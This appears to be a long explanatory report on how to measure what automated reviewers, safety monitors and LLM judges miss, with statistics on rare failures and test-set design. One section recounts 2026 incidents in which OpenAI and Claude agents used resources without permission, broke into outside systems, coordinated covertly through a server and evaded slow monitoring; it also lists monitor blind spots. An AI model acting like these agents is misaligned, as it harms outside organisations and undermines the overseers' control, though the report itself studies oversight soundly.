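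Here is an invented example. Suppose that the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Extending the line gives the last three rows:

| Number of queries | Chance of a dangerous answer to the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
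| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

Asking each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have produced no dangerous answers. Yet the forecast is that a million queries will include one that, when asked repeatedly, gets a dangerous answer about once in every 15 attempts.

Jones and colleagues could forecast several kinds of behaviour, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had sampled. But forecasting from a few thousand test queries to billions of real ones would mean extrapolating by a factor of around a million.

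The forecast also depends on the straight line continuing beyond the sample and on the test queries resembling those users will send. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast after launch. But a forecast made from ordinary questions could be far too low if people deliberately search for weaknesses. Testers also have to choose which behaviour to measure, so they can't use the method to anticipate a failure that nobody has thought of.

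Searching directly for failures, as Petri's auditor does, has different weaknesses from forecasting. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others because it looks in the wrong place. The two approaches work well together, since a search can discover a type of failure and a forecast can then estimate how often it will happen.

### Measuring mental-health emergencies in ChatGPT

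In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is 70,000 people for every 100 million weekly users. OpenAI cautioned that these conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are rare.

Even a tiny false-alarm rate can distort an estimate like this. A detector that recognised no real emergencies but wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 would also produce a figure of 0.01%. If a detector raised no false alarms but missed half the emergencies, the estimate would be half the true rate.

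OpenAI also assessed ChatGPT's responses with help from more than 170 mental-health and medical experts. It estimated that an update had cut the rate of guideline-breaking responses in real traffic by 65%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that, on test prompts, the share of responses that followed the guidelines rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and from 77% to 91% for suicide. In difficult conversations, experts found 39% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from the older GPT-4o.

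These figures come from different conversations and different comparisons, so they needn't match. OpenAI uses high-risk test prompts as well as real-world data, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT mental health guardrails*. Such prompts provide enough hard cases to compare two models, which a random sample of messages wouldn't. The new model still got 8% of the psychosis prompts wrong, but it may fail people in a real crisis more or less often than that, because they may be harder or easier to help.

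The experts' verdicts are also an imperfect ground truth. OpenAI reported that clinicians rating the same response agreed with one another 71–77% of the time. When an automated grader disagrees with one clinician, another clinician might have agreed with the grader.

Some emergencies can't be recognised from a single message. In a later update, OpenAI described warning signs that become clear only over the course of a conversation. It has also developed tests that simulate long mental-health conversations. A test made of single prompts would miss a model that responds well at first but badly after hours of conversation with the same person.

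### Who discovered the agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had reached or broken into outside systems without permission, mostly during training and testing. Nobody planned these incidents as tests of oversight, so they give some idea of how developers learn about failures they didn't expect.

| Unauthorised activity | Began | Who first noticed, and when | Delay |
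|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents leaving messages for one another on an internal server | 12 May | OpenAI staff, about 26 May | About two weeks |
| OpenAI agents posting on a German wiki | 24 May | A wiki moderator, 2 June | Nine days |
| An OpenAI agent entering an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, in a later review, 11 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI agents breaking into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | Up to five days |
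| Claude models breaking into three organisations | April at the earliest | Anthropic, in a later review, 23–24 July | Up to about three months |
| An OpenAI agent reaching an outside chatbot | 20 September | An automated monitor, the same day | About 15 minutes |

The delays run until somebody first noticed something, which can be long before anyone understood it. The clearest example is OpenAI's message board. Agents in separate runs were supposed to work independently, but they began leaving notes for one another on a server meant to supply software packages. According to OpenAI, an internal team observed this in late May, along with agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue.

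The agents' activity brought the server down on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator control, and the responders took the server offline. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again a day later. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders handling the 5 July incident hadn't understood the significance of the message board.

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its agents until 20 July, after investigating a further alert. Both people and software had noticed warning signs weeks earlier, but people then wrongly judged that the signs weren't serious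 enough to stop the tests. Similarly, TikTok's software flagged a livestream that then stayed up.

The wiki incident also became public through outsiders. Willison's timeline shows that a moderator noticed the agents' posts on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam. The agents returned in mid-June and made about 13,000 edits in a week. Four independent researchers didn't publish their findings until September, even though roughly half of the agents' accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). NDTV reports that the researchers found the activity by accident while looking for unauthorised AI behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI may have known much earlier, because the posts stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a brief return in July. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged it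 hadn't disclosed the episode.

Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

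An automated reviewer stopped part of one attack. Claude had uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public registry of software for the Python programming language, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then it had run on 15 computers. Anthropic didn't learn of the attack until its own review in July.

Reviewing records after an incident is easier than monitoring because investigators know what to look for. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI ran the automated reviewer from its coding product on records of the agents' actions. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. This is encouraging, but OpenAI chose those runs because they were part of a known attack, and it reports no false-alarm rate for the experiment. The reviewer wasn't running during the original tests, because OpenAI had left out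 some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

By September OpenAI's monitoring had become much faster. When an agent reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, the monitor raised an alert after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. Even so, the run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. OpenAI then found similar cases that the monitor had rated as less severe than they were. In some of them, the agent hadn't obtained the information it was looking for, so the alert was misread as a failed attempt to get outside.

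An audit like Petri's would probably not have predicted the Hugging Face attack. The agents exploited unknown flaws in a real server, and an auditor's simulated server wouldn't contain those flaws. The agents also had a lot of time and some tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

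A judge that reads one transcript at a time can also miss coordination between agents. A single note on a server can look harmless even when hundreds of notes together would reveal a coordinated attack. In The Indian Express' *When AI agents slip the leash*, Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, says current monitors tend to miss coordination between agents, slow, persistent attempts, and the use of a permitted tool for an unintended purpose.

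Nobody can tell from the known incidents what share of such behaviour developers catch. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by an organisation that evaluates AI models, contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. None of the agents managed to disable monitoring or erase the evidence from their logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But the catalogue includes only cases that somebody caught and reported, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose. OpenAI is still searching its own records. According to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*, it has notified more than 100 organisations and expects to spend months reviewing about 50 petabytes of data.

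## Which serious problems do automated reviewers miss that people notice?

Auto mode's classifier let dangerous actions through when it misjudged what the user had agreed to, and other actions never reached it. Research has also found that LLM judges are poor at noticing missing facts, and that code-review products rarely raise objections that depend on knowing how a project works. But in one study AI reviewers caught nearly all of the major problems that people had raised, so these weaknesses don't affect every kind of review equally.

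### Facts missing from a document

AI scribes draft clinical notes from the audio of medical consultations. In three audits cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in such notes. The usual automated check is an LLM judge that reads the note alongside a transcript.

Suppose a patient says she is allergic to clindamycin, an antibiotic. If the note names a different drug, the judge can check that statement against the transcript and find the mismatch. But if the note leaves out the allergy, the judge has no statement to check. It would have to work out everything the note should contain and then find what is missing.

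To measure the difference, the researchers checked notes against transcripts, then made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. A judge scored both versions. *Paired discrimination* is the share of pairs in which the flawed version gets the lower score, with ties counting as half, so a judge that guesses gets 0.5.

The researchers tested eight judges built on the same language model, varying whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a yes/no verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. Paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

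In practice, a judge gets one version of a note and must decide whether to flag it. The table compares two of the eight judges with two remedies the researchers tested. The last column is *d′*, the measure of discrimination from signal detection theory, calculated here from the other two columns.

| LLM judge | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question, answered with a score | 8.3% | 6.5% | 0.1 |
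| Open question, answered yes or no | 42.3% | 32.1% | 0.3 |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| One prompt that lists and checks the facts | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.2 |

The yes/no judge catches five times as many omissions as the scoring judge, but mainly because it flags more notes overall, including complete ones. Neither judge can reliably distinguish notes with omissions from complete notes, so changing the threshold to reduce misses would increase false alarms.

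People don't seem to share this weakness. The physicians in the earlier study caught only about a quarter to a third of planted omissions, and about the same share of planted factual errors. They were reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients, though, so their results can't be compared directly with the judges'.

### Checking one fact at a time

Some judges miss omissions because of their instructions. The researchers work for Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and they included the company's own production judge in the test. Its prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the line didn't help. Detection was 13% with the line deleted and 26% with an instruction to report omissions in its place, while false alarms stayed at 12%. Detection was still far from reliable, and repeated voting didn't fix that.

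Splitting the question into smaller ones worked better. In the first remedy, a model extracts about 39 clinically important facts from the transcript without access to the note. A second step removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the importance of the rest. The judge must then decide whether the note contains each remaining fact. If a critical fact is missing, the system flags the note and names the fact.

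This replaces the judge's general question, "Is anything missing?", with a few dozen specific ones, such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?"

Asking for a separate verdict on each fact helped more than supplying the list of facts. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge a finished list but still asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination rose from 0.57 to 0.63. With a separate verdict on each fact, it was 0.79. A single omission is easy to miss in an overall score. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, which left little room for a threshold between them.

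The second remedy is a prompt, one of several written by an automatic prompt-rewriting program, that has the judge list the facts and check them all in a single response. It worked well only when the researchers let the model reason at length before answering, which they hadn't done for the eight original judges. It costs about a tenth as much per note as the first remedy, but it flags a problem only by giving a low score, so somebody has to reread the note to find the gap.

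Both methods did better on serious omissions. Of the 151 notes missing a critical fact, the first method flagged 39.7% and the second flagged 58.9%, which still left 62 unflagged. Both methods almost always failed when a note omitted a fact from its proper place but included it elsewhere. The first caught none of these 57 cases and the second caught four. This failure is less worrying because a doctor who reads the whole note can still find the fact.

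The first method is also worse than an ordinary judge at detecting invented facts, because adding an invented fact doesn't remove any of the listed ones. A clinic that used this method would need another judge to check for invented facts.

The results changed when the researchers tested the two methods on 261 notes from commercial AI scribes. At their original thresholds, the methods flagged 22% and 44% of the notes that had no verified errors from an earlier check. Some of these flags may have been right, because real notes leave out many facts and the earlier check could have missed some of these omissions. The researchers then reset the second method's threshold, and it flagged 32% of the notes with a known omission and 5% of the others.

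The choice of model also matters. A judge built on a Gemini model, asked only the open question, flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and between 1% and 4% of the complete ones, which is close to the first remedy's result. Unlike the original judges, this model always reasons before answering, so the improvement could come from the reasoning or from the model itself. It was still much better at detecting added or altered facts than missing ones.

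### Objections that depend on knowing the project

Coding agents often read an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with rules for working on a particular software project, like which commands to run and which folders to leave alone. One bad rule can change what an agent does throughout the project, and ordinary tests don't check whether the rules are true or wise.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, gathered 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised about changes to these files, excluding those that proved mistaken. They then ran the standard review feature of three coding products on the same 446 sets of changes, giving each product access to the whole project. Two people judged whether each AI review raised the same concerns.

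| Human concern | Number | OpenCode | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something is missing | 648 | 27 | 22 | 5 |
| A stated fact is wrong | 199 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| The rule has no practical value | 146 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The rule shouldn't exist | 98 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| The rule creates a security risk | 38 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The file refers to something that never existed | 38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All concerns, including other types | 1,912 | 75 (3.9%) | 62 (3.2%) | 25 (1.3%) |

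Together, the three products recovered 6.9%. The security row is the closest here to a test of severe harm. In one security concern, a reviewer warned that a rule letting an agent display any file could lead it to read stored passwords and send them to the company running the model.

OpenCode listed the "correct folder structure" among one instruction file's strengths, although the file referred to a folder that didn't exist. In another case, the author had decided to focus on one version of Python and ignore graphics processors for now, and Codex recommended the opposite on both points. Yang and colleagues give these as examples and don't estimate how often such cases occur.

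The third example from Yang and colleagues is weaker. A human reviewer confirmed that Java 21 was the current version with long-term support, but Codex and Claude Code both said it was Java 25. Yang and colleagues call that answer an invention, but Java 25 did become a long-term-support version in September 2025. The products may have judged an old file by newer facts, which is a mistake in this test but could help someone maintaining the file today.

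Some of the knowledge behind these objections isn't in the project's files, so a reviewer with access to the whole project would still lack it. A maintainer knows why a rule exists, whether anyone still follows it and what the team plans to do next. An agent may also treat the instruction file it is reviewing as instructions to itself, and in several cases the products obeyed the rules they were supposed to be checking.

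Yang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers are "structurally blind" to concerns that need human judgement. Their results only partly support this, because the products also missed concerns that needed very little judgement. They found at most two of the 76 concerns about spelling, layout and formatting, although AI reviewers in real projects comment on such things more than people do. They found at most nine of the 134 about commands or links that wouldn't work.

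Part of the explanation may be that reviewers could make many different comments on any file, and two reviewers seldom make the same ones. The study had no second group of people review the same changes, so nobody knows whether another human would have raised 5% of the concerns or 50%.

The missed concerns don't seem to have been mostly trivial. The change's author later acted on 71% of the concerns that all three products missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one product caught. Yang and colleagues relied partly on these authors' reactions to decide which concerns were sound. This inflates both figures but doesn't obviously explain the gap between them.

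Human review of these files is also inconsistent. In about 72% of a wider sample of 2,870 proposed changes, no one reviewed the instruction file substantively. The 1,912 concerns come from the minority of cases where a person read the file and objected, so they show what an attentive reviewer can notice rather than what reviewers typically notice.

### AI reviews of research papers

Automated reviewers did much better in a study of academic peer review. In *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?*, Wu (2026) took 20 computer-architecture papers with their original human reviews. Ten AI reviewers, each with different expertise and priorities, commented on every paper. Together they raised 84% of the human reviewers' 687 points.

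The AI reviewers did best on the most important points raised by human reviewers, matching 139 of the 145 major ones (96%), 86% of the moderate ones and 41% of the minor ones. If this held for other kinds of review, an AI system's misses would mostly be harmless. Wu describes the severity ratings as the human reviewers' own, but according to the procedure earlier in the paper, a language model assigned them while converting the reviews to a standard format. The pattern therefore depends on which points that model rated as major.

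The test also favored the AI reviewers. They made about 94 comments per paper, and a comment counted as a match even if it only addressed a related angle on a human reviewer's point. Roughly half of the matches were only partial, so a stricter rule might halve the overall recall. Claude Opus 4.7 both wrote the comments and decided which ones matched. Some matches may come from complaints that apply to almost any paper, such as a request for more experiments. Comparing each AI review with human reviews of a different paper would show how many.

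*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared the paragraphs that people and three AI systems commented on in 70 machine-learning papers. On average, people commented on about 16 paragraphs per paper, and the AI systems commented on about seven of those, or fewer than half. The AI systems also commented on about 15 paragraphs that people did not.

This is compatible with Wu's result, because two reviewers can make the same complaint about different paragraphs, or different complaints about the same one. But people and AI systems also differed in what they commented on. People wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as its novelty or scope. The AI systems concentrated on technical details, claims and experiments. A long AI review could therefore fail to mention that a paper's central idea is worthless.

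### Why recall was 4% in one study and 84% in another

Scoring accounts for some of the difference. Yang and colleagues' judges had to find a passage in the AI review that raised the same concern, whereas Wu accepted partial matches. Wu's AI reviewers also made far more comments. With four AI reviewers instead of ten, average recall fell from 85% to 72%, and the number of comments per paper that matched nothing in the human reviews fell from 29 to 9. Codex, by contrast, dismissed about a third of the changes in a short review that didn't discuss the instructions.

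Reviewing a research paper also differs from reviewing an instruction file. A paper is written to persuade strangers, so it contains most of what a reviewer needs, and reviewers in a field apply similar standards to every paper. An instruction file is written for one project, and whether a rule in it makes sense may depend on a conversation that nobody recorded.

Automated reviewers' instructions also affect what they miss. Wu's software classified 92 of the 111 missed points as outside the priorities of all ten AI reviewers, and the other 19 as points that a suitable reviewer failed to raise. Yang and colleagues used each product's standard review feature, and they suggest building future reviewers around their list of 16 types of concern. Asking about each type separately might help, as checking each fact did with clinical notes, but it couldn't supply a maintainer's unrecorded reasons.

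Both studies treat human comments as the ground truth. An AI reviewer therefore gets no credit for finding a flaw that people overlooked and no penalty for missing one, as in Zefr's comparison of videos. Planted errors avoid this problem, though they may differ from the mistakes people naturally make.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran a test of this kind, using one review system with six language models. GPT-5.5 did best, catching 71.6% of the planted errors. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 68.1%, and the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, caught 33.0%. The six models together caught 83.3%, so the others found some errors that GPT-5.5 missed. GPT-5.5 was also the model inside Codex, which had the lowest recall on instruction files, so a model's ranking can depend on the task and the software around it.

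### Weak reviewers and lenient ones

An automated reviewer can have low recall because it can't distinguish serious problems from harmless cases or because its threshold for flagging them is too high. Lowering the threshold helps if the reviewer is too lenient, but a reviewer that can't recognise the problem needs more information, a better way of asking the question or a better model.

Recall alone doesn't show whether a reviewer failed to detect an error or detected it but didn't report it. In Nguyen and colleagues' planted-error test, the commercial product Reviewer3 caught only 26.5% of the errors, but it limits itself to a few high-priority comments per paper, so it may have detected others that it didn't report. Brevity is less likely to explain the low recall of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which caught 33.0% of the planted errors, while Grok 4.1 Fast caught 52.6%. In the same team's test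 on real papers, Gemini made about 14 comments per paper and Grok made about five.

False-alarm rates make the answer clearer. *SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) describes software that turns real programming problems into tests for AI coding agents. Some of these tests are unfair, for instance because they require a function name that the problem description never mentions. The team compared how well three language models and two experienced people spotted faulty tests. The last column shows each model's estimated recall, based on the signal-detection formulas, if it raised false alarms as often as the people did.

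| Reviewer | Recall | False-alarm rate | Estimated recall at the people's false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.1% | 61.5% | about 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.4% | 42.3% | about 81% |
| GPT-5 | 37.0% | 15.4% | about 57% |
| Senior reviewer | 99.1% | 30.8% | 99.1% |
| Lead reviewer | 96.3% | 30.8% | 96.3% |

GPT-5 was both lenient and poor at detecting flaws. A lower threshold for flagging tests might raise its recall from 37% to about 57%, still far below the human reviewers' recall. Claude Sonnet 4 had nearly the same recall as the human reviewers, partly because it also flagged most of the sound tests. At equal false-alarm rates, the recall gap between the best and worst models shrinks from 55 percentage points to about 24.

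These estimates are rough. Wang and colleagues' published percentages are consistent with a sample of 216 faulty tests and only 26 sound ones, so changing a few verdicts on sound tests would change the false-alarm rates considerably. The human reviewers may also have had an advantage if the verdicts treated as correct came from colleagues trained to apply the rules the same way. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

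Faults were also common in this sample, appearing in about nine of every ten tests. If they were rare, people would probably miss more of them, as the radiologists did in the clinic. If only one test in every thousand were faulty, Claude Sonnet 4 would raise more than 600 false alarms for each fault it caught, at the same false-alarm rate.

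## How are test sets built when real cases are scarce?

To measure a miss rate, testers need harmful items whose correct verdicts they already know, and severe ones are hard to collect. Random sampling finds few of them. At one severe item in 10,000, the rate in the first worked example, testers would have to review about 3 million items to find 300. They therefore rely on real incidents, synthetic cases, planted cases and deliberately ambiguous cases, each of which distorts the results differently.

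### Where severe cases come from

Real incidents show what goes wrong, but they are few, and a test can include only those that somebody noticed. Both limits apply to the 52 real oversteps that Anthropic used to test auto mode.

A language model can quickly write thousands of synthetic cases, including examples of harms that haven't happened yet. The synthetic cases are often too obvious, because a model asked for something harmful may write a textbook example. Auto mode's classifier missed a much smaller share of Anthropic's 1,000 synthetic data leaks than of the real oversteps, although the two sets also covered different harms.

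Synthetic cases can also be unusually hard to detect. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) describes a way to generate harmful comments by simulating people with different personas. Four detection models averaged 31% accuracy on these comments, compared with 63% on the existing dataset the scenarios were based on and at least 69% on five others. In *NodeSyn* (2026), safety classifiers missed structured synthetic questions about self-harm more often than questions written by people or generated without the structure.

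A hard case isn't necessarily realistic, though, or even harmful. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, two language models checked whether the generated comments were harmful and accepted 82% to 100% of them, depending on the setting and on which model had written the comments. If a harmless comment stays in the test with a "harmful" label, a detector that correctly lets it through will be counted as having missed a harmful one.

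Testers can plant a harmful item in real material, which gives them a known answer and realistic surroundings. Airports do this with threat image projection, and Anthropic did it by replacing one permission prompt with a dangerous command. The weakness is that a reviewer could catch the planted item only because it looks out of place, as a threat might when pasted into a friendly conversation about gardening.

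*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* gives a rough measure of how much easier constructed errors can be to detect. Counting ties as half, the best of its eight original judges scored the flawed note lower in 94% of pairs when the researchers had constructed the error, but in only 83% when the error came from a separate collection that physicians had labelled. The judge had no transcripts to check the notes in that collection against, which probably explains some of the gap.

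Deliberately ambiguous cases are useful for finding a reviewer's limits. AmPermBench uses vague requests to delete or cancel things. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) describes a test set in which each scenario appears with four different sets of permissions, so a reviewer that ignores who authorised the operation can't get all four right. But the tester decides how many ambiguous cases to include, so the miss rate on these tests doesn't estimate the miss rate in everyday use.

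### Building a clinical note with one fact missing

A good planted case can take a lot of work to make. The clinical-note benchmark uses pairs of notes that are identical except for one fact. These notes came from simulated American appointments, consultations that the researchers wrote themselves, and recordings of British doctors with actors as patients.

The notes that clinicians had already written for each consultation were unreliable as an answer key. The researchers checked 98 of them against the transcripts, and every one had at least one discrepancy that could affect how a reader understands or treats the patient. The average was 10.7 such discrepancies per note in the British collection and 7.1 in the American one, and missing facts were the most common problem. If a doctor's note left out an allergy that an AI scribe correctly recorded, a test that used the note as its answer key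 would count the allergy as an invention.

The 100% figure comes from a single language model applying a strict standard, and the British notes are brief summaries by design. Clinicians' notes may therefore be better than it suggests, but they still weren't complete enough to serve as an answer key. The researchers built one from the transcripts instead:

1. A language model read the transcript, without any note, and listed the facts that a complete note should contain. It had to support each fact with a quotation.
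2. Three further model checks looked for facts that the transcript didn't support, facts that were trivial or missing, and information from outside the transcript. The researchers allowed one revision and dropped most lists that still had serious problems.
3. A model corrected the clinician's note against the list, which produced the clean note.
4. Another model found every place where the clean note stated a chosen fact. The fact was then cut, mostly by software, to make the flawed twin.
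5. Models from two different families checked that the fact was gone, that nothing else had disappeared with it and that the note still read naturally.

With the original instructions, the first step sometimes stated garbled audio from the British recordings as fact, and 19 of the 57 lists from these recordings failed the checks. After several corrections, 4 failed. To measure accuracy, the researchers also ran the extraction on consultations whose facts they had already listed by hand. It recovered 646 of the 650 listed facts and revealed 13 gaps in the handwritten lists.

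Removing a fact was harder than finding one. Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, 55 (44%) failed the checks. In 29 of the failures some trace of the fact remained, and in 28 the note no longer read naturally; some failed both ways. The main difficulty is that clinical notes repeat information. About a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place, as did about half of the critical details that a scribe might plausibly get wrong. Some targets were also too broad to remove cleanly, such as a patient's whole "surgical and medical history".

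The researchers discarded the failures, which made the remaining answers more reliable but changed the mix of cases. A fact that appears once is easier to remove than one that appears three times, so complete removals over-represent facts that appear once. To cover facts that appear more than once, the researchers also made partial removals, in which they cut the main statement of a fact and left a fragment or a restatement elsewhere. Of 151 such attempts, 114 passed.

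The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, each made up of a flawed note and a clean version of it. The flawed note omits a fact in 298 pairs and adds or alters one in the other 202. The clean notes are needed to measure false alarms. One method in the study, which checked each fact separately and flagged a note if any was missing, would have caught nearly every omission, but it also flagged 98.7% of the clean notes.

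### Getting graders to agree on severity

A test of severe harms also needs a consistent way to decide which cases are severe. Researchers often measure consistency with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two graders agree with how often they would agree by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each grade. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

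The correction for chance agreement matters most when severe cases are rare. Suppose two graders each label 10% of items severe at random. They will agree on 82% of the items, because both will label 81% "not severe" and 1% "severe". Their kappa will still be 0, because all of that agreement is due to chance.

In the clinical-note study, two language models graded 171 details as critical, supporting or peripheral, according to how much it would matter if a note got them wrong. They agreed on 66%, but chance alone would have produced just under 59%, so kappa was only 0.18. One model was also much stricter, grading as critical 37 of the 52 details that the other called supporting. A reviewer's miss rate on "critical" omissions could therefore depend heavily on which model did the grading.

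The researchers then wrote a rubric. An error is critical if the next clinician might plausibly act differently because of it, or if it removes a safeguard such as an allergy warning. It is supporting if it weakens the record without doing either of those things, and peripheral if it has no plausible clinical consequence. A grader who can't decide between two grades must choose the lower one. Two models using this rubric to grade 683 details reached a kappa of 0.66.

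The rubric accounts for only part of the increase, because the researchers also changed one of the models and the set of details. With the rubric, kappa in the original, harder comparison was between 0.50 and 0.56, still a large improvement.

Agreement between models doesn't make the grades correct, since both can make the same mistake. The rubric also made the models stricter, and one model's share of critical grades rose from 51% to 64%. As an outside check, a clinician with no other role in the study graded 12 findings from a companion study without seeing the existing grades. Nine grades matched exactly and three were one grade off. That is reassuring, but 12 findings are too few to show much about how often the rubric leads to wrong grades.

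### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a reviewer misses a share *m* of severe cases. If the cases are independent, the chance that it catches all *n* cases in a test is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *m* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *m*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *m*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *m* is small, ln(1 − *m*) is close to −*m*, so

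*m* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is common in drug safety, where a trial may find no cases of a side effect that still affects some patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators require it for estimating how common such a side effect could be. For a reviewer that catches every case, the exact formula gives these limits:

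| Severe cases, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate | Recall the test supports |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 5.6% | at least 94.4% |
| 100 | 3.0% | at least 97.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | at least 99.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | at least 99.9% |

A company that wants to claim 99% recall on severe harms therefore needs about 300 severe cases, and its reviewer must catch them all. If the reviewer misses one, the company needs about 470 cases, and if it misses two, about 630. A reviewer whose true recall is 99% has only a 5% chance of catching all 300, and even one with 99.9% recall has about a 74% chance.

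Anthropic's 52 real oversteps were too few to support a claim of 99% recall, even if the classifier had caught them all. It missed about nine, which is enough to show that misses are fairly common but not to measure small improvements. Suppose a new version catches four of those nine and still catches everything the old version caught. The miss rate drops from 17% to 10%, but that could be chance. If each of the four changes had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all four would have gone the same way one time in eight.

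Breaking the results down by severity makes the samples even smaller. If ten of the 52 oversteps were catastrophic and the classifier caught all ten, its miss rate on catastrophic oversteps could still be as high as 26%.

### When 300 cases count as far fewer

The rule of three assumes that the cases are independent. Suppose a tester writes one scenario about a leaked password and makes 300 copies with different company names. A classifier that recognises the first will probably recognise the rest, so a perfect score shows little beyond its ability to recognise that one scenario.

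Real test sets often have a milder version of this problem. *Same Operation, Different Permission* has 160 test inputs, but they come from 40 scenarios with four inputs each, and the paper cautions that the inputs aren't independent scenarios. A standard adjustment gives the effective sample size:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *k* is the number of inputs per scenario and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a scenario. If a reviewer's errors within a scenario had a correlation of 0.5, the 160 inputs would provide about as much information as 64 independent ones. With a perfect score, the upper bound on the error rate would be about 4.6%, compared with 1.9% if all 160 inputs were independent.

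The hijacking test of auto mode had 72 scenarios, each run ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. The upper bound on the success rate is 0.4% if every attempt is treated as independent, but about 4% if only the scenarios are counted. Repeated runs show whether the same attack sometimes works, but not how the system would handle a different attack.

In the clinical-note study, several pairs can come from one consultation and share a transcript, so the 495 pairs in the main test contain less information than 495 unrelated pairs would. The researchers therefore calculated their confidence intervals from whole consultations rather than individual pairs.

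A larger sample also doesn't help if the cases differ from those the reviewer will meet in use. When the researchers moved from constructed notes to notes from commercial AI scribes, recall for omissions rose from 25% to 52% for the method that checks each fact separately, and from 37% to 85% for the single prompt. False alarms also rose steeply. The first method judged an average of 2.0 facts absent from each real note, compared with 1.1 from each constructed one. Testing on constructed notes therefore underestimated both methods' recall and false alarms on real notes.

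Even a count of zero misses depends on how well people looked for them. When a drug trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the search was. Thoroughness also matters when people label real incidents, because if they mistake a dangerous action for a safe one, a classifier that lets it through is scored as correct.

### What a sound test set reports

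The table lists the facts about a test set that a reader needs to judge a miss rate, along with what the clinical-note researchers provide.

| What to report | Why it matters | Clinical-note benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases at each severity | A good average can hide failures on the worst cases | Main test has 151 critical, 103 supporting and 39 peripheral omissions |
| Source of each case | Different sources distort results differently, and some cases may be near-copies | Every pair has a record of its origin |
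| Who labelled the cases | Labellers may make mistakes or share the reviewer's blind spots | Language models did most of the work; a physician among the authors checked 94 items |
| Results on cases the developer never saw | Developers can tune a reviewer to the test | 151 pairs from 47 consultations, which the prompt-rewriting program never received |
| People's results on the same cases | A miss rate doesn't show whether people would do better | None |

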